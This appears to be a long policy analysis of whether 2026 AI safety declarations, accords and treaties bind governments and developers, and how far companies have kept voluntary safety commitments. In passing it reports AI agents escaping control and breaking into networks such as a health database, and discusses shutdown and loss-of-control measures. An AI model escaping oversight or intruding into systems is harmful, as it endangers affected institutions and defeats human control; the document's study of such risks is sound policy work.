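The Paris Declaration is a closer case. Leaders of nine countries signed it, and under the Vienna Convention a head of state or government can bind a country without presenting special authorization. The signatories "agree to publish" findings and "commit to offer" channels for whistleblowers, wording that resembles the list of commitments in the Doha minutes. They also did not state that the text is not legally binding, though careful drafters often include such a statement. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, European and North American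 governments stated that their agreement was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty.

Even so, a court would very probably find that the governments did not intend to bind themselves. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands has no clause on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. Many of its promises have no date, and in several the signatories only recognise that something would be useful. The text also uses "we" for companies and governments together. A company cannot be a party to a treaty under the Vienna Convention, so when all the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards, "commit" cannot mean a treaty obligation for the companies, and it would be odd if the same word meant one for the governments.

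The Dutch government filed the text as a "diplomatic statement", and the Élysée tagged it as a press release. These official labels also suggest that the text is not binding, though the Court would give them little weight.

Under EU law, member governments may not make treaties on their own that could affect common EU rules, and the AI Act already has such rules on evaluating frontier models and reporting incidents. Finland, France and the Netherlands would therefore have needed the EU's involvement to bind themselves on these subjects. They signed without it, which also suggests that they didn't think they were making a treaty. This is evidence rather than proof, since a similar constitutional argument failed for Bahrain in 1994, when a text it considered political was found to be binding. Bahrain has since signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration.

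### A promise by one government

A state can also bind itself through a public promise of its own. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and ministers announced publicly that the tests planned for 1974 would be the last in the atmosphere. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 1974, the Court held that these statements bound France to stop. France had to make the promise publicly and intend to be bound by it, but nobody had to accept it or give anything in return.

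The judges cautioned that a court should interpret a statement restrictively when it limits a state's freedom of action. A chamber of the Court did so in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's head of state had told a journalist that the government would accept the findings of an African commission even if it drew the frontier through Mali's capital. The chamber refused to treat the remark as binding, partly because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one.

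That reasoning makes it harder to enforce the Paris Declaration as a set of individual promises, because its nine governments met in person or by call and could have agreed on a treaty. President Emmanuel Macron wrote afterwards, in a post reproduced by Stanciuc, that the meeting had obtained *engagements de tous*, "commitments from everyone". In French, an *engagement* can be a legal undertaking or merely a pledge, and Macron was describing what others had promised as much as what France had. The promise on whistleblowers is the best candidate for a binding declaration, since it is public and unconditional and the governments can carry it out themselves. It would still be surprising if a court enforced it, because nothing in the text suggests that the governments thought they were giving up a legal freedom.

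The *Nuclear Tests* route may be more useful for the future. If a US president announced that the United States would warn, within 24 hours, any country attacked by an American-built AI agent, and made it clear that this was a legal commitment, other countries could rely on it without any negotiation or Senate vote.

### The UN's texts

General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, but the Assembly's decisions on running the UN itself are binding, and Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges member states to pay their shares of the budget. Security Council decisions bind all members under Article 25. But in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice advised reading a Council resolution's wording carefully before concluding that it is binding.

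| UN text or event | Does it bind states? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No | The Assembly recommends and encourages |
| Global Digital Compact | No | States make commitments, but in an annex to an Assembly resolution rather than a treaty |
| Resolution 79/325 | Only within the UN | The UN must run the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but no state has to attend or follow advice |
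| Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | Only within the UN | The members hold office despite the American vote against them |
| Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 | No | Members gave speeches, and the accounts of the meeting mention no decision |
| Second Committee's draft on AI governance | No | It would be a recommendation even if the full Assembly adopted it |

Consensus does not change these conclusions. An EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars notes that the Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus, and describes it as a place where countries can bring their regulatory approaches together and, where appropriate, make them interoperable. This is a sensible way to prepare for common rules, but a government that takes part and remains unpersuaded has broken no law.

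### Whether repetition could create custom

States can also acquire duties through custom, without signing anything. A customary rule requires a general practice among states and a belief, called *opinio juris*, that the law requires that practice. If governments test frontier models because they think it prudent, or because a minister promised to, the second requirement is not met.

The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows how hard the belief is to prove. No state had used such a weapon in war since 1945, and the Assembly had repeatedly passed resolutions condemning their use. The Court accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of an emerging rule, depending on their content and how states adopted them. But many states had voted against several of these resolutions or abstained, and the nuclear powers continued to rely on deterrence. The Court therefore found that the resolutions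 did not prove that customary law already banned the use of nuclear weapons.

The UN's record on AI offers much less evidence of a binding rule. Resolution 78/265, the strongest text adopted by consensus, encourages testing but doesn't require it. Governments were openly divided on the more recent Russian draft. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the Court also looked for the practice of the states that a rule would most affect. For frontier AI, these are the United States and China, and neither has signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. The US science adviser rejected any move towards global governance in a speech to the Security Council, which is evidence that the United States does not believe it has a legal duty.

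An older custom may be more useful. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Suppose a developer in California finds its AI agents inside an Australian health database and tells the US government, which does nothing. Australia could argue that the United States had breached this duty.

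Governments disagree, however, about whether the *Corfu Channel* rule applies online as binding law, and UN cybersecurity experts have listed a similar principle among voluntary norms. The rule would also depend on what the government knew, so it would not cover the days before anyone noticed the attack. Still, it gives some legal weight to the sentence in the Call about developing and using AI in line with international law. That sentence created no new duty, but the signatories remain bound by whatever international law already requires of them.

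### What EU law adds

Von der Leyen signed the Call as president of the Commission, and she may have needed the Council's approval to do so. In *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), decided in 2016, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding document with Switzerland without the Council's approval of the final text. The document concerned Swiss payments to the EU's newer members. The judges reasoned that even a non-binding agreement involves a choice about the EU's interests and policy, and that the EU Treaties give this choice to the Council.

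The Commission could reply that the Call is a statement that leaders endorsed, not an agreement negotiated with another country. Its demands on testing and incident reporting are also close to existing EU policy. The proposal for an international institution is harder to defend this way, because EU leaders had not yet decided what to ask of other countries. If the Council had not approved the signature and chose to object, the Commission might lose in court. Losing would have little practical effect, because the court would be cancelling a signature that created no duties.

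The judgment matters more for the next text, because a commissioner who wants to join a negotiated agreement on incident reporting should go to the Council first, even if every clause uses non-binding language such as "we recognise". This could be one reason the Commission did not sign in Paris.

A non-binding text can also have some effect in national courts. *Grimaldi* (C-322/88) concerned an Italian worker in Belgium who wanted compensation for a hand condition he blamed on years of using a pneumatic hammer. The Commission had recommended that governments recognise more occupational diseases, but Belgium's list did not include his. In 1989 the Court of Justice held that such recommendations give individuals no rights by themselves, but that national judges must take them into account, particularly when the recommendations help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules.

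National courts must consider relevant recommendations adopted under the EU Treaties, but neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration is such a recommendation. The Commission could adopt one based on them. If it recommended a common classification for AI incidents, and a Dutch hospital later sued a developer for negligence, the Dutch judge would have to consider that classification when EU rules on incidents were relevant to the case. The developer would not lose merely because it had ignored the recommendation, but it might have to explain why it did.

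### What the companies' promises are worth in court

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other seven companies cannot have made a treaty, and they probably did not make a contract either. A court would look for an identifiable party to whom the company owed the promise and, in English and American law, for something that party gave in exchange. A government could meet both requirements by writing the Paris promises into its purchasing contracts. A company selling it a model would then have to maintain a shutdown mechanism to be paid.

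Consumer law does not need a contract of that kind. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices deals explicitly with traders who break a code of conduct. A breach can count as misleading if three conditions hold:

- The commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational.
- The trader tells customers that the code binds it.
- The breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

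The developers' promise to have shutdown mechanisms "during training and internal use" might meet the first condition, since an inspector could check whether one exists. Their promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" would be less likely to meet it. A company can easily avoid the second condition by never mentioning in its advertising that it signed in Paris. The third may be the hardest to meet, because few people choose a chatbot for the safety arrangements in the developer's laboratory, although more might after the events of the summer.

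American law is broadly similar. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. Because it had no general privacy law to enforce, the FTC used this power to enforce Facebook's voluntary privacy promises to its users. Facebook settled the case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

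California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closest to a rule written for this situation. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claimed to have a working shutdown mechanism when its engineers knew otherwise could be penalized, but one that was late in building a mechanism it had promised probably would not be.

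The same distinction applies in securities law. A company does not commit fraud just by breaking a promise. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, an investor has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that this caused the investor a loss. A broken promise can meet this test if the company never meant to keep it or later falsely reported keeping it.

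Companies selling shares to the public for the first time face a stricter rule. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors can usually sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing such a sale in September. In its leaked prospectus, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters, as cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim they were not told about the danger, but it would not excuse a specific false claim, for example that outside experts had tested every model before release.

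OpenAI has postponed its own share sale, but the anti-fraud rule also covers private fundraising. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models' first break-ins. If the company assured investors in the meantime that it acted on such warnings, the internal record could help show what it knew.

These laws protect customers and investors, so they leave out most of the people an escaped agent could hurt. A hospital whose network an agent destroys may have bought nothing from the developer and own none of its shares. It would have to sue for negligence, and the Paris promises could serve as evidence of what a careful developer does. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by promising less, and heavy liability for broken promises would encourage this.

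### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three scales for rules, which sort these texts less crudely than "binding" or "not binding". *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. *Precision* is how clearly it defines what they must do. *Delegation* is how much authority outsiders, such as a court or an inspectorate, have to interpret and apply it. A rule can be high on one scale and low on the others.

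Three provisions on incident reporting show why this is useful:

| Provision | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration: signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting | None | Low: no deadline, and no agreed definition of an incident | None |
| Code of Practice: first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach | Indirect: voluntary, but a way to show compliance with Article 55 | High | Medium: the AI Office receives the reports and judges compliance with the Act |
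| AI Act, Article 55: report serious incidents "without undue delay" | High | Medium: legal duty, but no number of days and a disputed definition | High: the Commission can impose fines, and the EU's courts can review them |

The Code's five-day deadline is more precise than Article 55's phrase "undue delay", but Article 55 has more legal force. This is deliberate, because drafters can revise a deadline in the Code more easily than Parliament and the Council can amend an article. The two texts also depend on each other. A company could ignore the deadline if Article 55 did not support it, but with only Article 55 to follow, the company could argue for months about what "undue" means.

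The shutdown promise would score a little higher than the Paris clause on reporting, because an engineer can tell roughly what developers promised to build, even though they set no time limit for using it. But the developers accepted no legal obligation and gave nobody the authority to check compliance. A deadline would improve only precision. If the governments want more delegation, they could ask the AI Office or a national testing institute to inspect the mechanisms with the companies' consent and publish the results, which would not require a treaty.

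### Two contrasts: the White House accord and the Council of Europe convention

On 29 September 2026, between the Call and the Paris Declaration, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not sign the Paris text. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

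According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies should also prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

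This is more concrete than most of the Paris Declaration. The accord is fairly precise about who checks the controls and who receives the reports, but much less precise about how much risk is acceptable. It also delegates some of the checking to an outside auditor.

The accord still creates no legal duty. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's fines of up to 3% of turnover, which the same companies risk in Europe. Calling the accord "morally binding" means that the companies ought to keep it. That may shame an executive who breaks the promise, and the laws on deceiving consumers and investors apply as they do to the Paris text, but no judge can order a company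 to keep the accord merely because it signed.

Trump has other ways to put pressure on a company. In June the Commerce Department showed with its export-control directive how quickly it could force a developer to switch off its models. A company might therefore take the accord very seriously without being legally bound by it. But the pledge is only as dependable as the administration's interest in it, whereas a legal duty would remain in place if that interest faded or a new president took office.

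The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, with clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and from the European Council. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States were among the first to sign.

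Signing the convention does not make its duties binding. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had not taken effect as of September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. A state that has signed but not ratified is required only to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose.

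Ratifying the convention would also commit states to little on frontier models. They must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have ways to assess and reduce risks to them. The convention contains no threshold for computation or capability, no deadline for reporting incidents and no clause on loss of control. Each state may choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

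The convention has an advantage over the AI Act on one disputed point, the testing of systems not yet in use. It exempts research on such systems unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might well cover a test in which an agent escapes and reads patients' records. But the state, not the convention's own institutions, would then be responsible for acting against the company. The convention provides for no inspectorate or fines, and only requires states to report to a conference of the parties and settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

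On the three scales, the convention is high on obligation for states that have ratified it once it is in force, low on precision and fairly low on delegation. The accord is not legally binding but is more precise. A developer's safety team would have to change more of its work to follow the accord than to satisfy most governments' likely readings of the convention. Turning the Paris Declaration into a treaty without making its wording more precise would therefore achieve less than the declaration's critics might hope.

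### Whether to begin with non-binding texts

Supporters of starting with non-binding texts make four claims, each partly right: governments can agree on these texts quickly, persuade more states and companies to join, revise them as AI changes, and turn them into law once everyone has some experience.

The Paris Declaration did come quickly, seven weeks after the Call, while the Council of Europe's convention took years to negotiate and was still not in force a year after its first signatures. But treaties are slow mainly when governments are in no hurry, and the summer's break-ins frightened governments much less than the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 did. After Chernobyl, states adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force in October.

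Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that soft law lets states cooperate while giving up less sovereignty. This fits the governments in Paris, and OpenAI and Anthropic even better, but it fits the United States and China badly. Neither signed, even though the texts would have placed almost no legal obligations on them. Softer wording cannot win over a government that objects to international governance itself.

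The case for flexibility is stronger for frontier AI than for most subjects, because nobody writing a capability threshold in 2026 could be confident that it would still make sense in 2029. But a treaty need not fix every number. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds all of them. Governments could do the same for AI thresholds if they were willing to be outvoted.

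Non-binding international texts have led to binding law before. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, which gave negotiators a starting point for a treaty after the Chernobyl disaster the following year. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 led to two binding covenants, but these entered into force only in 1976. The nuclear example is more relevant to AI but less reassuring, because the guidelines became law only after a disaster.

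Critics of non-binding texts argue that these delay binding law while AI models continue to improve. A government that has announced a pledge can claim to have acted, companies can cite the pledge when someone proposes a statute, and the weak wording becomes the starting point for later talks.

The United States supplies the best evidence for the worry about political cover. At the launch of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". But it is unclear whether the accord delayed regulation. Trump had resisted new safety rules before it existed, so the accord may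 be a result of that resistance rather than a cause. The EU agreed on the AI Act after the G7's voluntary code and the Bletchley Declaration, which evidently did not satisfy its lawmakers.

Some companies prefer a pledge to a law and will say so in the next debate. But a company that has already paid for auditors and shutdown mechanisms has a reason to want its rivals to bear the same cost, and only a law can guarantee that. According to Mascellino, the accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but they set no date.

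The worry about wording seems to me the most serious, or would if the Paris text were the only model available.

Between September and November, the wording changed from "mandatory" testing to support for evaluation "where appropriate". Negotiators of a future treaty may treat this weaker Paris wording as the agreed position, although they would have to choose it over the firmer language already in the EU's Code of Practice.

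A slow treaty would not protect anyone from next year's models either, so the delay argument supports national legislation, which can arrive sooner, more than it supports skipping the pledges. It also supports deadlines. In 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, that deadline was about to pass without an agreement. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the group wanted a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee the agreement, but left the details to governments.

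Pledges and laws can therefore proceed together if the pledges include a next step. The Paris signatories could have set a date to review their pledges and named the ones they would put into law if companies did not keep them. They did neither, so the critics' suspicion of delay is hard to dismiss.

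## Whether companies have kept voluntary safety commitments

A company can keep one part of a promise and break another. A developer that promised to write and follow a safety policy might publish it on time but fill it with vague phrases such as "where appropriate". Another might test every model thoroughly but publish no policy. Studies of compliance therefore measure up to three things: whether a company has published a policy, how good the policy is, and whether the company acts on it.

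Researchers know most about whether companies published what they promised and least about how companies act, because few outsiders can observe work inside their laboratories. Most of the evidence concerns promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. In early December 2026, the Paris Declaration was less than a month old, and it sets no deadlines, so researchers could not yet call any signatory late.

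### Publication: the Seoul frameworks

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul meeting. The deadline makes this promise unusually easy to check. Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and at what point it would find them intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds it had set, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later.

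METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR records only that a document exists and does not endorse its contents.

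Within days of the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked whether each of the original 16 companies had done everything it promised, and concluded that most had not. Meta and xAI were among those that failed this stricter test, although METR's list includes frameworks from both. xAI's first version was only a draft.

The gap had not closed by the summer of 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reviewers were still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework, more than a year after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, so the AI Office may hold a document from Mistral that the public has not seen. That document would help a regulator but would not fulfil Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish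 a framework.

### Quality: what the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a subject it never mentioned and 25% on one it covered partially. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider", so the Paris clause in which developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate" would lose points.

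The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

These scores look poor partly because the researchers compared a new industry with much older ones. They also calculated a fairer benchmark by taking the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

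Some of the gaps matter for the demands of 2026. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

The grades apply only to what companies have written, so a company can score well and still have bad practices. For example, it could score well for having a capability threshold even if it had set the threshold too high to catch anything. A company may also do more than it writes down. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third. They disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score so that others can check them.

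xAI shows how text and conduct can diverge. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and it did so without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. In August it published the final framework, which no longer contained the thresholds. Stelling's team also found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places and had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. A reader who saw only the August version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded any limit.

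The grades are now history for at least one company. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Conduct: the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders
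- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
- prioritise research on risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024.

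The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored only 4, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date.

Scores varied widely between commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies did best on marking AI-made content, averaging 92%, but those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

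Of the studies, this one comes closest to directly testing whether companies kept their commitments, but it measures only the conduct they chose to disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but did not disclose this scored the same as one that did not guard them at all. Companies may also have good reasons to keep their security measures private.

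Wang's team also sometimes scored companies generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The promise to "protect children" was so vague that almost any constructive step would satisfy it. The team recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require each company to report what it has done, for instance after six months. The Paris signatories didn't specify such evidence or require such reports.

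### How a scoring method can change the order

An assessment of whether a company has kept its commitments depends heavily on what the company discloses and how much weight each question gets. For example, a hypothetical company, Alder, does all four things it promised but publishes evidence of only two. Another, Birch, does three and publishes evidence of all three.

| Practice | Alder | Alder's points | Birch | Birch's points |
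|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Does it, publishes evidence | 1 | Does not do it | 0 |
| Protection of model weights | Does it, publishes nothing | 0 | Does it, publishes evidence | 1 |
| Incident-reporting procedure | Does it, publishes nothing | 0 | Does it, publishes evidence | 1 |
| Public report on the model's limits | Does it, publishes evidence | 1 | Does it, publishes evidence | 1 |

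If every practice counts equally, Alder scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, and Birch scores 75%. Someone with full access to both companies would give Alder 100% and rank it first.

Now suppose a researcher thinks outside testing matters most and counts it three times. The maximum becomes 6 points. Alder gets 3 + 1 = 4 points, or 67%, while Birch still has 3, which is now 50%. Alder takes the lead although neither company has changed anything. If testing counted double, the two would tie at 60%.

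Real rankings are just as sensitive to weights. Anthropic's narrow lead in the Stelling study depends on weighting the four groups of criteria equally. If identifying risks counted three times as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead 32.8% to 31.5%. Wang's team gave every question one point, but this still weights some topics more than others. Seven questions cover public reporting and two cover rewards for outside researchers, so public reporting counts 3.5 times as much.

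Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, and even large ones, though more reliable, can depend on what a study measures. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also covers research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had written a fairly detailed framework but did less of the other things AI Lab Watch counts.

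### Self-reporting under the Hiroshima Process

The G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers lists 11 actions. Since February 2025, companies have been able to describe how they carry out these actions by answering a standard OECD questionnaire. The first answers, from 19 companies, appeared that April, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

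The OECD then reviewed 25 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The review compares what companies say about subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but does not grade the companies. The OECD does not verify the answers before publishing them, and each company is responsible for its own answers. The review therefore shows only which companies answered and what they claim to do.

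The answers are also hard to compare. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, most reports described risk management in general terms with few numbers. Some companies wrote about a particular model and others about the whole firm, and some marked questions as not applicable. A company could answer that it "conducts red-teaming" or that it spent 2,000 hours attacking one model. The questionnaire accepts both answers, although the second gives a regulator something to check.

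Participants told the organisers that reporting had benefits inside their companies. This is plausible, because someone must find out what the company actually does before answering. But it is weak evidence of compliance, because companies that found the exercise embarrassing could decline to take part.

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026, and companies had until 1 September to submit answers for its next review (OECD, 2026). The 2025 review therefore covers only the first round, which used the old questions.

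### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the most recent broad assessment, and it combines all three kinds of measurement. Some of its 37 indicators cover whether a company has signed or published something, others cover the quality of its safety framework, and others cover its conduct, including military work and the response to serious incidents. The indicators also include results from standard safety tests run by groups such as Stanford University, which do not depend on the company's own account.

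Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, on the US school scale from A+ to F. They based their grades on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

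The table sets the grades beside three commitments that this group of companies might have made.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Framework promised in Seoul | EU Code of Practice | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Published | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Published | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Published | Signed | Not signed |
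| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Published | Refused | Not signed |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not published | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No promise | Not signed | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Published | Safety chapter only | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No promise | Not signed | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not published | Signed | Signed |

Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter took the top three places and two of the bottom three. Mistral made all three commitments and came last, while Meta refused the Code and came fourth, so a signature is a poor guide to a company's overall grade. Mistral's F is not a finding that it broke the Code, because the reviewers were grading safety in general, with the Code's provisions as background. Their evidence also ends two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act and five months before the Paris Declaration.

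Since the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, but some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

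The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral observer. In two of its ten indicators on information sharing, it gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that statement and still keep all its safety promises. Two indicators are too few to explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores, but they are another reason to give little weight to small differences.

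The reviewers' most serious finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

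### When a company rewrites its own promise

Anthropic's change of policy is the best documented of these retreats. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set a level of protection for each level of model capability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not commit it to pause unilaterally.

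Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

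The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations was "currently not possible".

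Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

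Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy separates the measures the company will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In February, its models did not yet require that review.

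Whether this was a breach depends on which promise one means. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels. If so, the condition for a pause was never met, and the company did not break its own rule. But Anthropic also describes the thresholds as ambiguous, which weakens this defence. If the company could not always tell whether a model had passed a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether it should have paused. Anthropic says it added the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, which is to its credit, but this is the company's own account.

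*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Their complaint makes more sense as one about trust than about the policy's wording. People who joined, funded or praised Anthropic partly because of the pause commitment could reasonably have expected it to still be in place when keeping it became inconvenient.

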